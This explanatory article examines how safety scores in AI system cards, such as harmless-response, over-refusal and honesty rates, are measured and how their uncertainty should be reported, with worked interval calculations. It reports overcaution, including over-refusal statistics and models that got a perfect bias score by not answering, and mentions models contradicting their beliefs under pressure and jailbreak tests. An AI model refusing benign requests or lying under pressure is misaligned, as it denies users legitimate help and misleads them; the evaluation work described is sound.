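# Uncertainty reporting for safety scores in AI system cards and model cards

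## What are the safety scores in a system card, and why are they uncertain?

A system card, or model card, is the document that a developer publishes with a new AI model to report how it tested the model's safety and abilities. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issues one with each release, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, keeps its cards on a public website. Much of a card consists of scores that measure how often the model responded safely to harmful requests, refused harmless ones, or stated falsehoods. Developers usually print these next to the previous model's scores, and readers compare the two to judge whether the new model is safer.

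Each score is a measurement, made by running the model on a limited set of test questions and marking its answers. Different questions, another run or a different marker would have given a slightly different score. The size of this variation determines whether a difference between two models' scores is meaningful.

### From the model card to the system card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) introduced the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which proposed that developers attach a record of one or two pages to the models they release. Most of the group worked at Google, and they presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They had in mind programs that recognise faces or flag toxic comments. Some of these programs worked well for one group of people and badly for another, so the researchers wanted results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex and skin type. They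 hoped to reach engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and people affected by its decisions.

The original model card template includes an entry for "approaches to uncertainty and variability", such as standard deviations and confidence intervals. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to explain how they arrived at these figures, for instance by averaging five runs. They asked for confidence intervals "when possible", which left the decision to developers, and for some display of variation, such as error bars. They thought intervals were especially important when results are split by group, which leaves fewer cases behind each number. Their own sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives 95% intervals. They did not expect the format alone to prevent misleading results, and wrote that a card's usefulness relies on the integrity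 of whoever creates it.

Cards spread quickly, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 of them. For the most capable models, they also grew from short records into roughly book-length documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has more than 190 pages and covers weapons, hacking, child safety, honesty and the model's own welfare before mathematics and coding. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has chapters on biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to improve AI itself. A review of another Anthropic card, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, treats over 200 pages as the usual length.

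Few people read a whole system card. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through new cards section by section, and had reviewed so many by 2026 that *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concentrates on what had changed. Regulators are also a likely audience, since Anthropic refers in its card to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Most of the numbers in a card come from the company that sells the model, and Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests in-house.

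### What the scores measure

Three kinds of safety score are relevant here. The first is the harmless response rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the model's response did not facilitate the harm. Flat refusals count as harmless, as do replies that redirect the person to something safe. OpenAI's nearest measure is the "safe completion rate", which its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) bases on whether the company's safety policies disallow the model's response and actions.

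The over-refusal rate is the share of benign requests that the model declines. Testers pick requests that touch a sensitive subject but deserve an answer, such as a nurse's question about a dangerous dose. Without this second score, a model could do perfectly on the first by refusing everything. For example, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) reports that some of the company's models got a perfect score of zero on a test of social bias because they weren't answering the questions at all. Staff discovered this only after a colleague who had helped develop the test asked about it.

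Honesty scores measure more varied things. Some come from factual questions that the model must answer from memory. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and Anthropic computes a net score by subtracting the incorrect answers from the correct ones. A model that guesses more often can give more correct answers and more false ones, so the net score should be reported with its breakdown. Other scores come from a test named MASK. Testers first draw out what the model believes, then pressure it through the user's messages or the developer's instructions, and count how often it contradicts its own belief. MASK has little to do with factual accuracy, so a model could be wrong about the world and still score well.

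### From prompt to printed score

The harmless response rate depends first on the prompts, the messages that testers send to the model. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. OpenAI builds its main set from difficult conversations with real users, around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. Any such score depends partly on chance, because another few hundred prompts of the same kind would contain a few more or a few fewer tricky ones. A harder problem to fix is that the whole set may differ from what users ask.

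The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison between models. For one of its tests of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's safety training), OpenAI used attacks that other AI models had designed against its earlier models, and it acknowledges that those earlier models should be expected to do worse. A new model could score better than them on this test and still be just as easy to jailbreak with attacks designed against it.

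A model's answers vary from run to run because language models choose each piece of text at random from a list of likely continuations. The same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a partial answer on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, attributes further variation to hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly and to chance events in the simulated environments where models act as agents. Testers can run each prompt several times and average the results. Anthropic runs each of about 1,600 scenarios twice in one of its automated audits. In its tests of longer conversations, the user's messages also vary, because a second model writes them from a script outline by policy experts.

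A person or another model grades each answer as safe or unsafe. Either kind of grader can be wrong. Anthropic noted in 2023 that human judgments vary with the evaluator's creativity, motivation and ability to spot flaws. A model grader can repeat the same kind of mistake throughout a test. Errors can shift the score even if the grader is equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless answers. Suppose 97% of answers are harmless and the grader misjudges 1% of each kind. Nearly all the errors will be harmless answers marked as harmful, so the measured rate will fall to about 96.1%. Scores also depend on the grading rules. Anthropic uses a separate rubric for each risk area in its conversation tests and advises against comparing scores across areas.

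A safety score also depends on the test settings. Testers can run a model with or without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the conversation) and with its step-by-step "thinking" on or off. Anthropic reports one figure without a system prompt and another with the prompt from its consumer website, and it pools results from both thinking modes when a model offers them. Anthropic also found that formatting changes as small as relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space, could change accuracy by about 5% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge.

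Testers also have to decide how to score awkward cases. For example, Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that treated every refusal as a failure. Settings can also be wrong. Less than three weeks after publishing its GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI revised the model's results on a health benchmark because of a misconfiguration.

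Finally, the developer averages the marks and prints the average beside the previous model's. The previous model's score is often a new measurement, not a copy from the older card. OpenAI explains that its comparison values may come from later versions of the earlier models, and that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores directly with those in past cards. Anthropic attributes shifts in its older models' scores to "routine evaluation updates". A difference between the scores in two cards may therefore reflect a change in the test.

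### How far off a score may be

These problems fall into two kinds. Sampling error is chance variation in which prompts the testers drew and which responses the model gave. Systematic error does not average out with repetition, and can come from a grader's blind spot, an unrepresentative set of prompts or a wrong setting. The usual statistics account only for sampling error.

Suppose a developer sends a model 300 harmful prompts, and the grader marks 291 of the answers as harmless, which makes a harmless response rate of 97%. Reported alone, the 97% is a point estimate, a single number with no indication of how far off it may be. If the developer repeated the test many times, each time with 300 new prompts of the same kind, the results would scatter around some long-run rate. The standard error is the typical distance between one result and that rate. Here it is about 1 percentage point,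 or three answers out of 300.

A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, in this case from about 95% to about 99%. A card might print this as 97% (± 2%), though not all developers print intervals. The 95% confidence level means that if the developer ran the test 100 times and built an interval each time, about 95 of those intervals would contain the long-run rate. Nobody can tell from a single test whether its interval is one of the 95. Using more prompts narrows the interval, but halving its width takes four times as many.

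A larger test does not reduce systematic error, and it can make a wrong score look more certain. Suppose the grader in this test misses one harmful answer in four. It flagged nine, so there were really about twelve, and the correct score was 96%. If the developer runs the test again with 30,000 prompts and the same grader, the interval shrinks to about plus or minus 0.2 points but stays around 97%, with the correct score well outside it.

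If the new model's predecessor gave 285 harmless answers out of 300, or 95%, the new model leads by two points. This lead does not establish that the new model is safer, because both scores have sampling error and the difference between them combines the two. Treating the tests as separate samples gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for the difference and a 95% interval from roughly −1 to +5. The new model may therefore be anywhere from slightly worse to a good deal better on prompts of this kind.

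When the same grader scores an older and a newer model, its systematic errors can partly cancel in the comparison, but only if they affect both models similarly. If the newer model writes longer replies, with harmful details further down, the grader may miss more of its failures than of the older model's, and this alone will make the newer model look safer.

Developers make comparative safety claims of varying strength. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios, where "significantly" can mean "a lot" or "by more than chance would explain". The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 uses phrases such as "broadly comparable", "slightly lower" and "within the margin of error". The last phrase is meaningful only if someone has calculated a margin of error.

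Even when the gap between two safety scores clearly exceeds chance, it is only a difference in test results. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety evaluations are experiments, and that we should ask the same two questions about them that biologists learn to ask about a laboratory result: what did the researchers measure, and which claims does that support? CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes many of the metrics as proxies, or imperfect stand-ins for the risk that people care about. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both measure the harmless response rate without the extra safeguards in their products, so even a perfectly measured rate would differ a little from what users of Claude or ChatGPT encounter.

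## Which developers print intervals, and for which scores?

Anthropic prints intervals beside most of the harm and refusal scores in its cards but doesn't state what kind they are. It omits intervals for several other safety scores. OpenAI gives labelled 95% confidence intervals for one group of jailbreak tests in its GPT-6 Astra card. Google's earlier Gemini cards gave the change from the previous model. Within a single document, one score may have an interval while another a few pages away has none.

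Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, is a good example. The two names refer to one model with different safeguards, and Anthropic uses both in its tables. The list below gives the card's scores and some from two other cards, with test sizes in brackets where the Fable 5.1 card includes them.

| Developer | Card | Safety score | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
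| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Election integrity, malicious coding, malicious computer use | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Harmless response rate, single requests | "±", unlabelled |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Over-refusal rate, single requests | "±", unlabelled; none at 0% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Child safety; suicide and self-harm; disordered eating | "±", unlabelled; none at 0% or 100% |
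| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Election integrity (300 harmful and 300 benign single requests) | "±", unlabelled; none at 0% or 100% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Social bias in question answering | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Malicious coding (61 harmful and 61 permitted prompts, 10 runs each) | None |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | Malicious computer use (112 tasks) | None |
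| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Static jailbreak tests | 95% confidence interval, labelled |

### What Anthropic's intervals cover

The first safety table in the Fable 5.1 card gives the harmless response rate when the model writes one reply to a single message. Anthropic reports 94.67% (± 0.73%) without a system prompt and 99.53% (± 0.08%) with the one from its consumer website. Every score in this table has a "±", but Anthropic does not explain in the chapter whether it is a standard error or a 95% confidence interval. If it is a standard error, the 95% interval is about twice as wide as the printed one.

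Scores of exactly 0% or 100% have no "±" in these tables. Fable 5.1 refused none of the benign requests when it ran without a system prompt, so its over-refusal rate appears as 0%. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5, has 0.01% (± 0.01%) in the same column. A reader could take the 0% as more certain, but a model that refused nothing in a test may still refuse some benign requests outside it.

The intervals are widest for longer conversations, in which a simulated user tries to lead the model towards a harmful answer. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately in 60% (± 14%) of the conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its harmless response rate on single requests about the same subject was 99.30% (± 0.34%). The intervals for conversations about child safety and elections are narrower, at ± 6 and ± 5 points.

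Anthropic presents its other conversation scores as charts, and the caption doesn't mention error bars. One of these tests, on covert influence campaigns, is new and has 16 scenarios, from each of which Anthropic generated 10 conversations. Disordered eating has no conversation score because Anthropic's policy experts read the transcripts and describe in words what improved and what got worse.

Anthropic reports four results for each model on the social bias test, BBQ, and gives no interval for any of them. BBQ checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when it is asked, for example, which of two people was forgetful and the text does not contain the answer. The text on political even-handedness also gives percentages without intervals. On 1,350 pairs of prompts, Mythos 5.1 treated opposing requests even-handedly 98.3% of the time, and its predecessor did so 94.9% of the time.

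Two misuse tests also have no intervals. In one, the model works as a coding agent and is asked for things like malware. In the other, it can operate a computer, and the harmful tasks include surveillance and large-scale abuse. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71% of the computer tasks, which corresponds to 96 out of 112. One task changes the score by almost a percentage point, so the second decimal place means very little. If the tasks are treated as a random sample of such requests, the 95% interval extends about 6.5 points to either side. Anthropic printed no interval for this test, although it printed one of less than a point for its largest test, which has far more data.

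In July, Anthropic left the "±" off the election scores in its Opus 5 card. In September it added intervals to its election scores, including those for older models, but still left them off the coding and computer tests. A rule that only some kinds of score need an interval therefore can't explain which scores get one.

### The missing test sizes

A reader who knows the number of prompts can work out a rough interval. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic gives this number for the election, political, coding and computer tests, but gives no total for the main harmful and benign request tests.

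The missing total matters because one of the printed intervals is hard to explain. Without a system prompt, the margin on the harmless response rate is 0.73 points for Fable 5.1 and 0.21 for Fable 5. Fable 5.1's lower score makes its sampling error somewhat larger, but this explains only a small part of the gap. If Anthropic used the usual formula for a percentage for both models, Fable 5.1's score came from about one-seventh as many answers as Fable 5's.

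A smaller test is not a very convincing explanation, though. Disordered eating, one of the subjects in the overall score, has its own table, and the intervals there imply that the two models gave about the same number of answers. Anthropic may have calculated the overall interval differently this time, or the figure may be a mistake. The number of answers behind each score would show whether the test had shrunk.

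Even when the number of prompts is given, a reader needs to know what Anthropic counted. Opus 5's over-refusal rate on the 300 benign election prompts was 0.17%, which would be half a prompt. Anthropic probably pooled both thinking modes, which would give 600 answers, one of them a refusal. Fable 5.1, whose score is in the same column, always thinks before it answers and so would have produced only 300 answers.

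Some results from outside testers appear as counts, which avoids this problem because readers can see the sample size and are less likely to mistake the result for a precise rate. The security company Gray Swan built an automated attacker to seek dangerous information from Fable 5.1. It got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and two of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses. In another exercise, testers split a cyberattack into innocent-looking pieces, and six of 10 sessions produced no working attack. The firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts, but Anthropic quotes its verdict that refusals were "consistently restrictive" without giving a refusal rate.

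### Bold type and rankings

In most of its safety tables, Anthropic bolds the best score and underlines the second best without accounting for uncertainty. With the consumer website's settings, for example, Fable 5 had a harmless response rate of 99.54% (± 0.07%) and Fable 5.1 had 99.53% (± 0.08%). Fable 5's score is in bold, although its lead of 0.01 percentage points is far smaller than either margin.

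In some captions, Anthropic notes that the bolding does not take the margin of error into account. The note appears under the tables for BBQ, elections, malicious coding and malicious computer use, though of these only the election tables contain any margins. It is missing from the main harmful-request table and from those on child safety and mental health, where readers could check the ranking against the printed intervals. The Opus 5 card from July has the same kind of note.

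The rankings without intervals can depend on a few answers. In the coding test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 share the highest refusal rate, 90.7%, followed by Mythos 5.1 with 90.3%. Anthropic ran each of the 61 malicious prompts 10 times, so this gap is about two answers out of 610. On one BBQ measure, where scores closer to zero are better, Opus 5 ranks above Mythos 5.1 with 0.02% against 0.03%.

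Rankings also appear in the summaries that most readers see first. In its summary for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports that, of the models it evaluated, this one helped with permitted security tasks at the highest rate and refused malicious requests at the lowest rate. Anthropic gives neither the rates nor a margin there, so a reader of the summary cannot tell how far Opus 5.5 fell behind the other models on refusals.

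### Honesty scores

Anthropic also mentions uncertainty for only some of the honesty results in its summaries. On factual questions, it places Mythos 5.1's net score slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". It reports without that qualification that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 states false facts "slightly" more often than Opus 4.8, which describes the size of the difference but not how well the test measured it, and the summary gives no margin.

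OpenAI divides the honesty tests in its GPT-6 Astra card between two chapters. The chapter on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) has one test, based on cases that users had flagged. Because users selected these cases, an interval around the score would not apply to the model's everyday error rate. The other chapter has tests of whether the model deceives users about coding work, and of what it does when its search tool is broken.

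### How the practice has changed

Anthropic was printing a "±" on safety scores by August 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.1. In the model's card, Anthropic reports an overall harmless response rate of 98.76% (± 0.29%), and separate rates of 98.45% (± 0.46%) for standard thinking and 99.06% (± 0.36%) for extended thinking. The overall margin is narrower because the overall rate combines both sets of answers.

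That abridged test used only English prompts. By 2026 Anthropic was testing in seven languages, which makes the score more representative of its users. The main table now pools results from the thinking modes, so unlike the 2025 table, it doesn't show whether one mode is less safe than the other.

Anthropic has kept the same broad layout in its latest card. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model on November 9, and Mowshowitz went through the card two days later. Harmful requests and agent safety still have their own chapters, in the same places as in September. Honesty is now a subsection instead of its own section, and a new test checks whether the model publishes harmful content to public software registries.

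The passages Mowshowitz quotes from the chapter on biological threats contain both counts and point estimates. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submitted work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The quoted sentence includes no range for either estimate, although graders are likely to differ a good deal on how long a hypothetical project would take.

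### OpenAI and Google

Where OpenAI prints intervals, they are easier to interpret than Anthropic's because they are labeled, whereas readers have to guess what Anthropic's "±" means. In the GPT-6 Astra card of September 3, OpenAI puts 95% confidence intervals in brackets after its scores for static jailbreaks, which are attacks written in advance and not adapted to the model's replies. OpenAI also cautions that "evals are subject to some variation". This is true of every score in the card, but without a number it is of little use to a reader deciding whether a one-point change matters, because the variation could be a tenth of a point or three points.

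These labelled intervals are hard to follow from one release to the next because the set of tests keeps changing. OpenAI published three more documents in the eleven weeks after the Astra card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), from October 7, has a heading for jailbreaks over several turns but none for static jailbreaks. It also has a deception test and a mental health benchmark that are absent from the September headings. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published nearly three weeks later, covers GPT-6.1 Terra and has a single jailbreak heading. Like the Astra card, but unlike the Sol and Luna update, it includes a chapter on harmful requests to agents.

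Some of this has reasonable explanations, since the documents cover different models and an addendum can be shorter than a full card. But an interval is most useful when the same test is repeated on the next model, and a reader looking for one OpenAI safety score to track through the autumn would have had few to choose from. The GPT-6.2 card of November 17 has a change log, where OpenAI can record corrections after publication.

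Google's earlier Gemini cards reported safety as a change from the previous model. This addresses a question many readers have, whether the new model is better. But without the underlying rates, outsiders cannot calculate how uncertain the change is, even if they know the number of prompts. Suppose unsafe answers fall by one percentage point in a test with 1,000 separate prompts for each model. If the rate fell from 2% to 1%, the 95% interval for the change is about ±1.1 points. If it fell from 20% to 19%, the interval is about ±3.5 points, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

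## What does a printed "±" mean, and when does it mislead?

Anthropic doesn't define "±" in the safety chapter of its July 2026 card, and its older cards don't make clear whether the symbol means one standard error or a 95% margin. The note under the corresponding table in the 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.1 doesn't define it either. If it means one standard error, the printed range contains the true rate only about 68% of the time.

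Whether "±" means a 95% margin or a standard error can change the result of a comparison between two models. In the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic reports harmless response rates of 96.94% (± 0.21%) for Claude Fable 5 and 96.67% (± 0.15%) for Claude Sonnet 5, both without a system prompt. The square root of the sum of the two squared "±" figures is 0.26 points. If the printed figures are 95% margins, this is the 95% margin for the difference, and Fable 5's lead of 0.27 points is just statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would arise less than 5% of the time between equally safe models. If they are standard errors, the 95% margin for the difference is 0.51 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Even with 95% margins, the result is borderline, because rounding alone could have added 0.01 points to the lead.

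### The case for labelled 95% intervals

In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, Arawjo (2026) argues that developers should draw 95% intervals and label them. The main objection to standard errors is that people treat a difference as certain when two error bars don't overlap, although a bar of one standard error misses the true rate about a third of the time. If two such bars just touch, equally good models would still show a gap at least that large by chance about 16% of the time.

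Overlap is also a poor guide with 95% intervals, though here it makes readers too cautious. Arawjo points out that when two 95% intervals just touch, a gap that large between the two scores would occur by chance only about 0.6% of the time. Two intervals can therefore overlap a little even when the difference is significant. For example, if the margins for Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 are 95% margins, their ranges overlap between 96.73% and 96.82%, yet Fable 5's lead exceeds the margin for the difference. Calculating that margin is safer than looking for overlap.

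Arawjo found that most developers who draw error bars use standard errors, often without a clear label. Under some recent benchmark charts, Anthropic says it computed the bars by "bootstrap sampling within problems". Bootstrapping means redrawing the recorded results at random many times to see how much the average changes. Anthropic doesn't say there whether the bars show a standard error or a confidence interval. If it redrew only the repeated answers to each problem, as the wording suggests, the bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test problems.

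Arawjo came across labelled 95% error bars only in a report by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. Arawjo still welcomes any error bar as progress, since only 16% of 445 papers on AI benchmarks included a statistical test.

### The standard formulas

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculations for AI tests. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar questions. The aim is to estimate the score that the model would get on the whole collection. For a rate p measured on n separate prompts, the standard error is

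SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

and the 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. For the difference between two models, A and B, the standard error is

SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

If both models answered the same prompts, comparing them prompt by prompt usually gives a smaller standard error than this.

The formula for a rate applies only when each answer either passes or fails. If answers can earn partial credit, the formula tends to make the interval too wide. Miller found this mistake in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models.

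Miller recommends printing the standard error in brackets with each score, together with the number of questions. The election scores suggest that the bracketed figures in Anthropic's cards are instead about twice the standard error, so readers who know Miller's advice might misread them. Mythos 5.1's harmless response rate on 300 harmful election prompts was 99.67% (± 0.66%), which means it failed on one prompt. The standard error of that rate is 0.33 points, half the printed figure. Fable 5's over-refusal rate on the consumer website was 0.67% (± 0.93%), or two refusals out of 300, and its standard error is 0.47 points, again about half the printed figure.

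The "±" in this table is almost certainly a 95% margin. Anthropic probably uses the same convention in its other safety tables, in which case Fable 5's lead over Sonnet 5 would just reach statistical significance. Anthropic could confirm this by defining "±" in the card.

### Repeated runs and related prompts

A correctly labelled 95% interval can still be far too narrow. The formula for a rate's interval is valid only if the answers are independent, and in many tests they come in related groups, or clusters. Several questions may concern the same passage of text, or testers may run one prompt ten times. A model that has difficulty with one passage will probably get several of the questions about it wrong, so the answers provide less information than the same number of independent answers would.

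For such cases, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

SE_clustered = √(SE² + C / n²)

For every pair of different answers in the same cluster, the formula subtracts the overall average from each answer's score and multiplies the results. C is the sum of these products, with each pair counted in both orders. If answers in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, C is positive and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives nearly the ordinary standard error.

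Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one (1.34 points against 0.44). On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems translated into several languages, it was almost twice the ordinary one. On RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage, clustering increased the standard error by about a tenth.

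The Opus 5 system card reports a refusal rate of 89.00% on Anthropic's test of malicious coding requests, which ran each of 61 prompts 10 times. If all 610 runs were independent, the standard error would be 1.27 points and the 95% margin about ±2.5 points. If the model always reacted to a given prompt in the same way, the nine repeats of each prompt would add no information, the effective sample size would be 61, and the margin would be about ±7.9 points.

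The correct margin lies between these two figures and depends on how consistently the model treats each prompt. A correlation, ρ, measures this consistency. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are always the same. With m runs per prompt, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). Readers can't calculate ρ for the coding test because Anthropic publishes only the overall rate.

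*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) gives some reason to expect a high correlation. It tested an OpenAI model on 100 harmful prompts, starting from a weak expectation that the model would refuse any given prompt either nearly always or almost never. The mathematical form of that expectation implies a ρ of 0.5, which would make the margin on Opus 5's score about ±5.8 points. That ρ is assumed, not measured, but it seems more realistic than treating ten runs of one prompt as ten separate prompts.

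The choice affects how Opus 5 compares with Sonnet 5, which refused 92.37% of the same malicious requests. If all runs were independent, the 3.4-point gap would slightly exceed its 95% margin of 3.3 points. If each prompt got the same result on every run, that margin would be about 10 points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt could narrow the margin, but the card doesn't include the data needed to do this.

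Running each prompt several times is still useful. Miller divides the uncertainty into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the model's varying answers to each question. Repeats reduce only the second part. In an example where questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats could cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question and calculating the standard error from those averages. For the coding test, this would mean using 61 averages instead of 610 separate results.

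Some of Anthropic's printed margins appear to ignore clustering. In the Opus 4.1 card, the overall margin is 0.29 points, exactly what the formula gives if the answers with standard and extended thinking are independent. If the model answered the same prompts in both modes, which seems likely, it probably tended to fail on the same ones. The overall margin should then be wider, possibly as wide as 0.41 points, the average of the margins for the two modes.

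The conversations about elections are a more serious case. Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios and generated 10 conversations from each. In the July card, Fable 5 behaved appropriately in 88% (± 6%) of the 120 conversations, and the ±6 matches a 95% interval for 120 independent conversations. If all 10 conversations from a scenario ended the same way, the margin would be about ±18 points. The ±6 is a best case, though the real margin is probably smaller than ±18 because Anthropic varied the user's persona and the length of the conversation.

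*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how badly ordinary intervals can fail in this situation. It tested a small open model on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the scores from repeated draws had a standard deviation (their typical distance from the average) of 2.7 points. With 10 variants each of 10 templates, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. The ordinary 95% interval stayed about the same width, so the share of intervals that contained the correct score fell from 99% to 51%.

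Correcting for clusters afterwards doesn't always solve the problem, because a handful of clusters gives little information about how much clusters differ. Qiu used a bootstrap that redraws whole templates, and with 10 templates its 95% intervals contained the correct score only 85% of the time. In a second experiment, on programming tasks from a few software projects, the intervals contained the correct score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. A test with 12 scenarios has only slightly more clusters than the 10-template experiment, so its intervals may also be too narrow.

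Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results and widens the new interval accordingly. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% in the tests where each problem's score was the model's average success rate. A developer that runs the same prompts on every new model already has the data to do this. It would need to calculate ρ separately for each test, since Qiu found that ρ was about 0.74 for maths templates and 0.04 for software projects.

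### Scores close to 0% or 100%

Developers design their models to score close to 100% on harmless responses and close to 0% on over-refusals. The usual formula works worst at these extremes because the term p × (1 − p) shrinks as the score approaches either end and is zero at exactly 0% or 100%. A model that fails no prompts would get a margin of ±0, even though the test leaves some uncertainty about its true failure rate. This may be why Anthropic prints no "±" beside these scores.

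When a score is near 0% or 100%, the interval can include impossible values. Fable 5.1's harmless response rate on child safety is 99.90% (± 0.15%), which extends to 100.05%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give a formula for when this happens. In a test of 300 prompts, it happens whenever the model fails one to three of them. Cutting the interval off at 100% would remove the impossible values, but the lower end would still be too high.

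A perfect score still gives a plausible upper limit for the model's failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model fails none of 300 prompts, the result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1%. At any higher rate, the chance of a perfect score would have been below 5%.

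The rule is familiar in medicine, where researchers may see no cases of a complication in a small trial. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the discussion to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. Later medical writers recommended reporting the upper limit on the risk of complications that have not yet occurred.

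*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to public sets of harmful prompts. No harmful answers to 520 prompts leaves room for a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. A perfect score on the largest set it considers, with 2,100 prompts, still leaves room for a rate of 0.14%. One failure in 1,000 harmful requests may be a lot for a product with millions of users, but a model with that failure rate would get a perfect score on the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73% of the time. Testers would need about 3,000 prompts to bring that probability down to 5%.

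In Anthropic's September election table, Mythos 5 has a harmless response rate of 100% with no margin, and Mythos 5.1 has 99.67% (± 0.66%). The models differ by one answer out of 300, though the 100% looks both better and more certain. By the rule of three, Mythos 5 could still fail on about 1% of such prompts.

### Intervals that work better

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, is one of several alternatives to the usual formula. It includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score. It calculates the standard error from each possible true rate instead of the observed score, so the standard error isn't zero when the observed score is 100%. For example, if a model's true rate were 99%, its score on 300 prompts would have a standard error of 0.57 points. A perfect score would be about 1.7 standard errors away, so the interval includes 99%. If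 the true rate were 98%, a perfect score would be about 2.5 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 98%.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which recommends the Wilson interval for tests of agents that operate computers, gives its centre and margin. With z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, they are

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p × (1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

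The interval's centre is close to the score the model would have if testers added two successes and two failures to its results. This shifts the interval away from 0% or 100%, and the effect shrinks as the test gets larger.

The 95% exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval includes every possible rate that would give at least a 2.5% chance of a result as high as the observed one or higher, and at least a 2.5% chance of one as low or lower. It contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but is often wider than necessary.

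A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0% to 100% is equally plausible at the start, then h harmless and f harmful answers give the distribution Beta(h + 1, f + 1). The interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Given the prior, it has a 95% probability of containing the true rate. Many people wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval this way.

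The table compares the four methods for a test of 300 separate prompts.

| Harmless answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian, even prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 291 (97%) | 95.1–98.9% | 94.4–98.4% | 94.4–98.6% | 94.4–98.4% |
| 299 (99.67%) | 99.0–100.3% | 98.1–99.9% | 98.2–100.0% | 98.2–99.9% |
| 300 (100%) | 100–100% | 98.7–100% | 98.8–100% | 98.8–100.0% |

The alternatives barely differ, but the usual formula puts the lower end too high in every row. For a perfect score, their upper limit on the failure rate is slightly above the 1% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability at each end.

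These intervals are easy to report even for very small samples. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of protective responses by Claude, Gemini and GPT models, ran each condition 30 times. When all 30 runs gave the same result, as they often did, it reports a Wilson interval of 88.6% to 100%. It warns that the intervals cover only variation between runs of its single scenario and don't support conclusions about other scenarios.

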